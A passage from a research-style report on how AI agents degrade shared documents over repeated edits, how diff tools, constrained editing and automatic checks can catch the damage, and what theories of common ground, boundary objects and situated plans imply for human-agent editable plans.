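Checking a few rounds at random isn't much better. If one round in ten does the damage and the user compares the versions before and after each of two rounds, they will catch the bad one only a fifth of the time. Otherwise, they will see two clean edits and may trust the model more. Comparing the current document with the last version somebody checked in full is safer because it covers every round in between. But that comparison also includes every change people wanted, a problem the benchmark avoids by using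 pairs of edits that cancel out.

The kind of damage also changes as models improve. In the weakest models, 70 to 73 per cent of the loss came from missing content, such as ingredients that had disappeared from a recipe. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, missing content accounted for only 22 to 27 per cent, and the rest came from content that was still there but wrong. A reader may notice that a plan has lost a step or become shorter, but a wrong price is easier to miss when all the steps are there. Better models seem to do less damage, but a larger share of it is hard to see.

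### How far the results apply to a plan

A five-step plan should survive much better than these documents. In a separate test of GPT-5.4 on lists such as calendars and playlists, documents of about 1,000 tokens kept 91 per cent after 20 edits, while those of about 10,000 tokens kept 60 per cent. The benchmark's tasks are also much more drastic than changing a budget, because most require the model to reorganise the whole document. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying content than on local changes to the text. But prose also degraded more than repetitive, structured text, and plans are usually prose. A long specification in ordinary English that an agent reorganises every week is closer to what the benchmark tests than a short plan is.

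Irrelevant material also did some harm. GPT-5.4 finished with 78 per cent when it received only the files it had to edit, and 71.5 per cent when it received the other files too. An agent that updates a plan often has a long chat in its context, which might have a similar effect.

The most important difference from ordinary collaboration is that no person looked at the documents between edits. This point is made in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification of the paper posted on 15 May 2026. The note calls the benchmark a stress test and says the results don't show how well people's work turns out. It also says commercial products can reduce the damage with checking procedures and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of such products, and it stands by the paper's main finding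 of a 19 to 34 per cent loss for the strongest models.

The models are also from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do considerably better. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 per cent with GPT-4o to 71.5 per cent with GPT-5.4, and the two models are only 16 months apart. Some newer models appear on a different leaderboard, NC-Bench's *Text Editing*, where Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 99.1 per cent for preservation. But Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, scores 99.7 per cent there, so the test is probably too easy to show whether models have improved. Even a score of 99 per cent could allow substantial damage over repeated edits. If each edit damaged 1 per cent of the text that was still intact, about 82 per cent would be left after 20 edits.

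### Tracked changes and small edits

Software can give the reader of a shared plan a second copy to compare, much like the other pilot's dial in the cockpit. The simplest way is to keep the old version and mark every difference, as word processors do with tracked changes. The comparison is exact because an ordinary program makes it. If the agent changed the venue's 9,000 to 9,500 while adding a speaker, the change would appear in the margin.

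Tracked changes work well only when there are few of them. If the agent rephrases every step, the wrong price becomes one mark among dozens, and models tend to change more than people would. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) took 200 revisions that people had made to scientific abstracts and asked models to improve the same passages. The models often changed text well outside the passage, which the paper describes as hard for a person to check by eye and likely to compound over a session. Telling the models how large an edit to make helped, but their edits were still significantly larger than people's. The instruction also made them worse at improving the weakest abstracts.

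Software can prevent the model from changing the rest of the document, much as a pilot can move one speed bug on an airspeed indicator and leave the others in place. Giving the model tools isn't enough. When Laban and colleagues let four GPT models read files, write files and run code, the models finished about 6 points lower on average than without tools. GPT-5.4 finished 3 points lower. The models could have used code to change only the relevant lines, but they more often wrote out the new files themselves. They also had to process two to five times as much text. The study used a basic set of tools, so a better set might still help.

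*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a stricter tool for scientific papers. The model may replace one block of up to 40 lines, and the software leaves every other line unchanged. The software then checks that the paper still compiles, that each citation is in the bibliography, and that each experimental number appears in a log of the results. If any check fails, it restores the previous version.

Yang tested this with the model qwen3.7-plus on 24 short articles, each planted with eight different faults, 192 in all. The software accepted 75 per cent of the model's edits. The rejected edits all came from two kinds of fault, where the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format didn't allow. After Yang added a sentence to the prompt explaining what to do instead, the software accepted every edit, and the share of all faults that the model properly fixed rose from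 70 to 85 per cent.

Even with these checks, 8 of the 144 edits accepted in the first run failed to preserve an unrelated sentence, possibly because a block of 40 lines can cover much of a short article. In normal use, when the software rejects an edit, it also falls back on having the model rewrite the whole section, which brings back the original risk. Yang's paper also compares the two methods using scripted edits. Rewriting a section spoiled the unrelated sentence all 192 times and PatchWrite never did, but the rewriting script always changed that sentence, so the comparison doesn't show how often a model would. Yang's own writing product uses PatchWrite.

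Protecting a document from unwanted changes can also prevent necessary ones, as the tests of VIS-ReAct showed. If the software lets the agent change only step 2 of the conference plan, the old sums in step 5 will remain. One solution is to record which parts of a document depend on each other. *LEDGER* (2026) presents an editing agent that uses a graph of these dependencies to find the text relevant to an edit. Its tests include 160 cases in which three to five edits build on one another. With such a record, the software could unlock steps 2 and 5 of the conference plan together and keep the other three fixed.

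### Automatic checks

An automatic check is most useful when it compares the document with something the model didn't write, such as Yang's log of results, just as the crew compares the card with the weight display. If the agent has a written quote from the venue, a program can check the price in the plan against it. Checking the plan against the agent's own summary of the quote would be much weaker, because both could contain the same mistake.

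The check also has to match each figure to what it refers to. If a paper swaps its own result with the one it is meant to beat, searching the log for every number will not reveal the error, because both numbers are there. Likewise, if the agent swapped the catering figure of 7,000 with the travel figure of 4,000, the plan would contain the same numbers and add up to the same total. Laban and colleagues avoid this by using programs that split each document into labelled parts, so that 200 grams is linked to the butter. They needed a separate program for every field, but software for plans might need only a few labels, such as the item, the price and the date.

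The researchers tried an easier check, asking GPT-5.4 whether anything important had changed. Its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in their own scores for documents that had stayed about the same length. Models used as judges tended to give high marks to damaged documents that looked similar to the original. A model might do better if it first received an exact list of the differences, but the experiment didn't test that.

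Airline procedures also specify when to check. The crew sets the markers while it has time to spare and compares them again on the final approach, whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. A user who approves a plan usually has to decide how much to check, and many approve it without changing anything. The software could make one check routine by showing, before every payment, each price or date that has changed since the user's last approval without anyone requesting the change. The list would usually be empty, so it would take almost no time to read.

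## Whether collaborators must understand the document in the same way

A list of changed prices can show the user that the venue now costs 9,500 instead of 9,000. It can't show whether the user and the agent mean the same thing by "the venue". The user may be thinking of the rooms, the projectors and the tax, while the quote that the agent found covers only the rooms. Since differences like this are always possible, someone might argue that an editable plan can't work at all:

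1. A person and an agent can coordinate their work only if they have common ground.
2. They have common ground about a document only if they understand it in the same way.
3. A language model doesn't understand a document as a person does.
4. So an editable document can't coordinate the work of a person and a model.

The conclusion is too strong. In Cocoa, for example, researchers removed irrelevant papers from a list and the agent continued from the remaining ones. But each premise has some support, and finding where the argument fails helps show what an editable document needs.

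### What working together requires

The case for the first premise comes from research on joint activity, in which people intend to work together and each person's actions depend on the others'. As an example of parallel rather than joint work, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes two researchers who each write half of a paper and put the halves together at the end.

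According to Klein and colleagues, partners in joint activity must be able to predict roughly what the others will do, have common ground, and let the others redirect them when circumstances change. These requirements depend on what they call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to take part, to give up some short-term goals for the sake of the joint work, and to repair misunderstandings. Anyone who wants to drop out has to tell the others.

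Suppose Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and wants to follow Alice's car. If they have agreed on this, Alice will drive more slowly and avoid complicated shortcuts. If a friend arranged it and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed, he may see her turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost and stop following. And if he takes a wrong turn, she may assume that he now knows the way and leave him. Both can see the same road, but how they interpret each other's driving depends on what each believes the other has agreed to.

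Another example is a misunderstanding of the word "presentation." Gary had given a talk in Scotland, and his colleague Dave was going to give it again in Vienna. Gary asked Veronica, his production associate, to send Dave the presentation. She sent the slides, but Gary had also meant the exercise handouts, which were in a separate file. Dave confirmed that he had received the presentation, so Gary thought everything was fine until he happened to stop by the day before Dave left. Klein and colleagues describe a general pattern behind such cases. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other doesn't realize they should know it, so they don't ask, and the first person takes the lack of questions as a sign that all is well. An agent that starts work on an edited plan without comment gives the user the same false reassurance.

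This supports the premise that coordination needs common ground, but it doesn't show how much is needed. Klein and colleagues also discuss motorists, who coordinate at high speed with little more than the rules of the road, indicators and brake lights, even though they have never met and share no goal except getting home safely.

Other researchers have doubts about the concept itself. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) had difficulty applying Clark's theory of grounding to a recording of abdominal surgery. In *The Trouble with Common Ground*, Koschmann argues that the theory doesn't adequately explain how meaning emerges during an exchange. Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) think that "knowledge in common" is too narrow to describe complex work, in which people share activities as well as concepts. These critics want a better account of how partners come to understand each other, but they don't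 suggest that partners can manage without mutual expectations. A modest version of the premise therefore still holds: partners need enough in common to predict each other where their work meets.

### Cooperation without agreement on meaning

The second premise is much weaker, and Klein and colleagues themselves reject it. They describe common ground as a continuing process of testing and repairing what partners believe about each other, "not a state of having the same knowledge, data, and goals." They also expect some differences in perspective to improve the work, because people have to reconcile them.

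A single shared display does not create common ground either. The American military tried to keep command posts coordinated by using one large battlefield map. During an exercise, a commander saw a critical event appear on the map but couldn't tell whether a member of his staff had noticed it, so he radioed that person to point it out.

The best-known evidence that people can cooperate while understanding things differently comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Annie Alexander founded the museum in 1908 to record wildlife that was disappearing. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted evidence for his theory that changes in the environment drive natural selection. The amateur collectors enjoyed expeditions and hoped to contribute to science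 and conservation. Trappers wanted money, and the university wanted prestige and funding.

Grinnell needed thousands of animals with precise details of where and when each had lived, and he couldn't collect them all himself. He gave collectors strict but simple instructions for preserving animals, labelling them and recording their habitat in a standard notebook, rather than trying to convert everyone to his theory. One handout, from his natural history course, even covered the punctuation of labels and how to pack the contents of an animal's cheek pouches. Star and Griesemer stress that these methods standardized how people worked, not what they believed or why they did it. An amateur who knew no evolutionary theory could follow them and produce results that a professional could use.

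They call the things that passed between these groups boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. They found four types:

- A repository is an ordered collection, such as the museum itself, from which each group can take what it needs.
- An ideal type is a deliberately general description, such as the idea of a species, which fits no single animal exactly.
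- Coincident boundaries give different contents the same outline. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both stopped at the state border.
- A standardized form collects the same information from people in different places.

The conference plan could work this way too. The organiser sees 15,000 as what the remaining sponsors will pay, the finance office sees it as a limit on invoices to one account, and the agent may treat it only as a number that a sum mustn't exceed. They can work together without sharing these views, as long as they all count the same items towards the total.

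That condition matters because the museum did depend on a shared understanding of some details. In 1911, Alexander complained to Grinnell that a trapper called Knowles had supplied two animals with broken skulls. She wrote that it was almost impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head. Knowles cared only about the price of a skin, which would have been fine if he had also understood what counted as an undamaged specimen. The mistake over the Vienna talk was similar. Veronica needed to know which files to send, though not Gary's views on decision making.

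Star and Griesemer's evidence is limited. They studied one successful museum and relied mainly on the records of its director and patron, so they may miss collectors who gave up or disagreed. Still, one clear case refutes the claim that cooperation always requires a common understanding. Partners need a common understanding only of the part of the work that one hands over to the other.

### Plans as a resource

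The third premise, that a model doesn't understand a document as a person does, assumes that a person can find a plan's meaning in its text. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman questioned this assumption in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a thesis that became a well-known book in 1987. It begins by comparing two kinds of navigator. A European navigator plots a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, a group of Pacific islands, has a destination but no plotted course, and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he can't describe his route. Suchman argues that all action, including the European's, is essentially like the Trukese navigator's.

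AI researchers of the time treated a plan as something like a program in a person's head that controls their actions. For Suchman, a plan is a resource that people use to think ahead, to discuss what they are doing and to explain it afterwards. She compares it to a map, which can leave out a lot because the traveller can also look at the ground. In *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021), a 1986 talk with a new afterword, Suchman argues that even when everything goes according to plan, carrying it out takes abilities that no plan can fully describe. For example, the instruction "Book the venue" leaves out whom to ring and what to do if there is a pillar in front of the stage. Her argument corrects readers, who have often taken her view to mean that people follow plans until something unexpected happens.

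If Suchman is right, two people who agree about a plan act on it in compatible ways, partly because they can see the same circumstances, even though they don't understand it identically. A model's access to information beyond the plan's text then matters more than how it represents the text.

Suchman studied this problem with a large Xerox photocopier. According to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013), the idea behind the design was that if users couldn't understand the machine, the machine could be made to understand them. A computer attached to the copier asked what the user wanted to copy, chose a plan for the job and displayed one instruction at a time. It moved on when it detected the expected action, such as pressing a button or loading paper in a tray.

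Suchman filmed pairs of people using the copier for the first time. Working in pairs, they naturally said aloud what they thought was going on. She then arranged the recordings in four columns, which also suit an edited plan:

| What the user does that the machine misses | What the user does that it detects | What the user sees it do | Why it responds that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user reads that a sponsor has withdrawn and decides that a cheaper dinner would do | 20,000 becomes 15,000 in step 2 | "Plan updated. Starting work." | The agent treats the sums in step 5 as settled |

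With the copier, most of what made people's actions understandable was in the first column. An observer could tell from their conversation what they were trying to do, but the machine detected only a few physical actions, as though "through a pin-hole". It was programmed to treat pressing a certain button at a certain point as a sign that the user was following the plan. If the user was doing something else, the next instruction could still look reasonable, so users might notice the misunderstanding only several steps later, when its source was hard to trace.

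An agent with a language model has access to far more than the copier did. It can read the whole plan, read the sponsor's email if the user allows it, and ask what the user meant. In 2021, Suchman wrote that there had been "notably little progress" towards machines capable of social interaction. That judgement is now out of date, but her point about unequal access still applies. Access is also unequal in the other direction, because an agent may have read forty venue websites that the user has never seen. The last column is now harder to fill in too, because the copier's designers had decided what each button press would mean, whereas nobody decided in advance how a model would respond to 15,000.

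The third premise is therefore true, but it doesn't support the argument's conclusion. A spreadsheet recalculates correctly when someone enters a new figure, without understanding the budget. The problem with a model is that its response to an edit is less certain, as the experiments with edited checklists and code showed.

### What kept the differences harmless

Differences in understanding did little harm in the museum because it had standard forms, stable habits and people who noticed when something was wrong, and an editable plan needs a substitute for each of these.

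Standard forms are the easiest to supply. If the plan had separate fields for the price of the rooms, the equipment, the tax and the last date for a refund, the misunderstanding about "the venue" would probably never arise. A model can fill in forty fields in seconds, but the user has to read them. Star and Griesemer warn that a procedure is sure to fail if one group imposes its own view on the others, so Grinnell had to get the details he needed without spoiling the collectors' expeditions. He also told the collectors to take full notes, even on things that seemed unimportant, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need. For the same reason, a plan needs some space for ordinary sentences as well as fields.

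Habits are more difficult, because partners have to know each other's habits. Klein and colleagues give an example from a flight simulator. A pilot has entered several altitude limits for the approach to one runway when air traffic control switches the flight to the runway beside it. The pilot enters the new runway, and the autopilot deletes the limits. A human co-pilot would have kept them, since they still applied. The autopilot does the same thing every time, but that didn't help pilots who expected something else. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 couldn't correct it before the aircraft broke a limit.

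Something similar could happen if the user changed the conference's city and the agent, when rewriting the plan, dropped the requirement that the oldest speaker shouldn't have to change trains. Models have habits, such as one coding model's tendency to skip a test, and a regular user can learn them. But the user didn't choose these habits, and they may change when the developer releases a new model. Grinnell's methods, by contrast, were still in use at the museum when Star and Griesemer wrote about it, some fifty years after his death. For the few things that matter most, Klein and colleagues describe a safer method, in which people set limits and a separate piece of software enforces them, whatever the agent does.

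Noticing breakdowns is the hardest part to replace. Alexander saw the broken skulls, Gary went through the slides with Dave, and the commander reached for his radio. A user who works with an agent may be less likely to notice, because people are very good at making sense of whatever they hear. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor's answers were random, but the students found sensible advice in them. When two answers contradicted each other, some students decided the counsellor had learned more in the meantime and changed his mind. A model's replies are far more coherent than random answers, so users have even less reason to suspect that the model has misunderstood them. This may be one reason so many people trusted the flawed plans in the experiment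 by He and colleagues.

An agent could help by reporting how it understood each edit. Klein and colleagues doubt that reporting back would have prevented the mistake over the Vienna talk, because Veronica would have done it only if she had been unsure, and then she would have asked instead. This objection is less serious for an agent, since software can require a report after every edit, but someone still has to read the reports and notice when one is wrong.

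Klein and colleagues also thought that no machine "today or on the horizon" could fully enter into the Basic Compact. They expected machines to become, at best, partners in the way a young child can be. Current models understand far more than they foresaw, but it is still unclear whether a model can commit itself to anything. For practical purposes, it is enough to ask whether the agent tells the user before it departs from the plan, which developers can test without deciding what a commitment is.

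### Writing down the purpose as well as the steps

Wang and Lu, in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, propose that people and agents should share much more than a list of steps. In this framework, published by Microsoft in 2025, they share a lasting, editable account of the whole activity, which Wang and Lu call the process. It has five parts:

| Part | What it records | Example from the conference |
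|---|---|---|
| Problem space | Goals, assumptions and limits | A sponsor has withdrawn, so the total must not exceed 15,000 |
| Workflow | Stages and what depends on what | The bookings in step 5 depend on the total in step 2 |
| Operations | Available tools and actions | The agent may ask for quotes but not pay deposits |
| Environment | Documents, results and other resources | The venue's quote and the speakers' replies |
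| Reflection | Checks on progress and reasons for changes | Do the bookings still fit the budget? |

The process sits between the interface, which could show it as a chat, a diagram or a timeline, and the models and tools that do the work. Wang and Lu also distinguish three kinds of change people may make: redefining the goal, rearranging the steps, and turning their attention to a different part of the work. This distinction would be useful for the conference. A lower budget could mean either a more modest event or the same event with cheaper catering, and an agent that treated these as different kinds of change would have a reason to ask which one was meant.

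Wang and Lu argue that chatbots, assistants built into applications, and agents all lack such an account. They say an agent's workflow "cannot be reshaped, extended, or reorganized once generated". That isn't true of the plan modes described earlier, but those plans seldom record why the user wants something or which steps depend on each other.

Their proposal is almost the opposite of Grinnell's method, since he left the purpose out of his instructions and they want to write it down. Each suits a different situation. Grinnell knew in advance what he needed from every animal, so a collector could follow the form without knowing what it was for. Gary's request was open to interpretation, and Klein and colleagues think the best remedy would have been for Gary to tell Veronica that he wanted Dave to run the same session as in Scotland. A user can't foresee everything an agent will meet while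 organising a conference, so the agent will often need to know the purpose to fill gaps in its instructions sensibly.

Writing down the purpose doesn't guarantee that both sides will interpret it in the same way, since on Suchman's account no document can determine its own interpretation. Wang and Lu call the process "a stable locus of meaning" but acknowledge that a person and an AI may still read it differently and will have to work to find and resolve the differences. They also warn that keeping the process up to date takes work and that too much structure may bias open-ended tasks early on. Their framework is purely conceptual, with no user study. In the Excel study, reading the plan prompted people to state far fewer requirements than the agent's questions did, which is some reason for caution, and a longer document could easily go unread.

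### What each line of research assumed about sharing

The theories in this report make different assumptions about the four senses of sharing, mostly because they were developed with different collaborators in mind. Few discuss sharing in these terms, so some entries in the table are inferences from the cases they cover.

| Line of research | Collaborator | Same text | Same reading | Same action | Know that they do |
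|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External representations | None; one person with a diagram or puzzle | – | – | – | – |
| Direct manipulation | A program with visible objects | Yes | Not needed | Yes, by fixed rules | The user can see the effect |
| Mixed-initiative systems | A program that guesses the user's goal | Yes | Estimated as a probability | Yes, for a few known actions | After asking |
| Shared notations such as Wrangler's | An interpreter | Yes | Not needed | Yes, by fixed rules | The user has a preview |
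| SharedPlans | People, or agents with recorded beliefs and intentions | Not needed | Yes, for the shared steps | Yes | Yes |
| Grounding (Clark and Brennan) | People in conversation | Not needed | Well enough for the purpose | Not covered | Yes, from evidence |
| Workspace awareness | Small groups of people | Yes | Taken for granted | Visible to the others | By watching |
| Distributed cognition in the cockpit | A trained crew | Yes | Yes, through training | Yes, through procedures | Yes, through cross-checks |
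| Joint activity (Klein and colleagues) | People, with machines as limited partners | Not enough | Only in part, with repairs | Predictable | Yes, through signals |
| Boundary objects (Star and Griesemer) | Groups with different aims | Yes | Only of the methods | Only where their work meets | In part |
| Plans as resources (Suchman) | People, and a copier with a help system | In part | Worked out in each situation | Depends on the situation | People can check; the copier couldn't |
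| Explicit process (Wang and Lu) | AI agents | Yes | Intended | Intended | Through reflection |

The column for the same reading varies most. Several kinds of collaboration work without it, so an editable plan can still be useful if a model reads it differently than a person does. The column for the same action varies less. When the collaborator was a program, fixed rules usually determined the effect of an edit. When it was a person, researchers could rely on training, procedures, or the person's ability to notice a problem and ask about it. A model that acts on a plan in English has no fixed rules for interpreting it, and it asks questions much less dependably than a colleague would. Only two of these lines of research considered AI agents or similar machines as open-ended partners. Klein and colleagues list what such a partner would have to do, and Wang and Lu describe a document that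 might help it, but neither tested whether an agent acts on an edit as the user expects.
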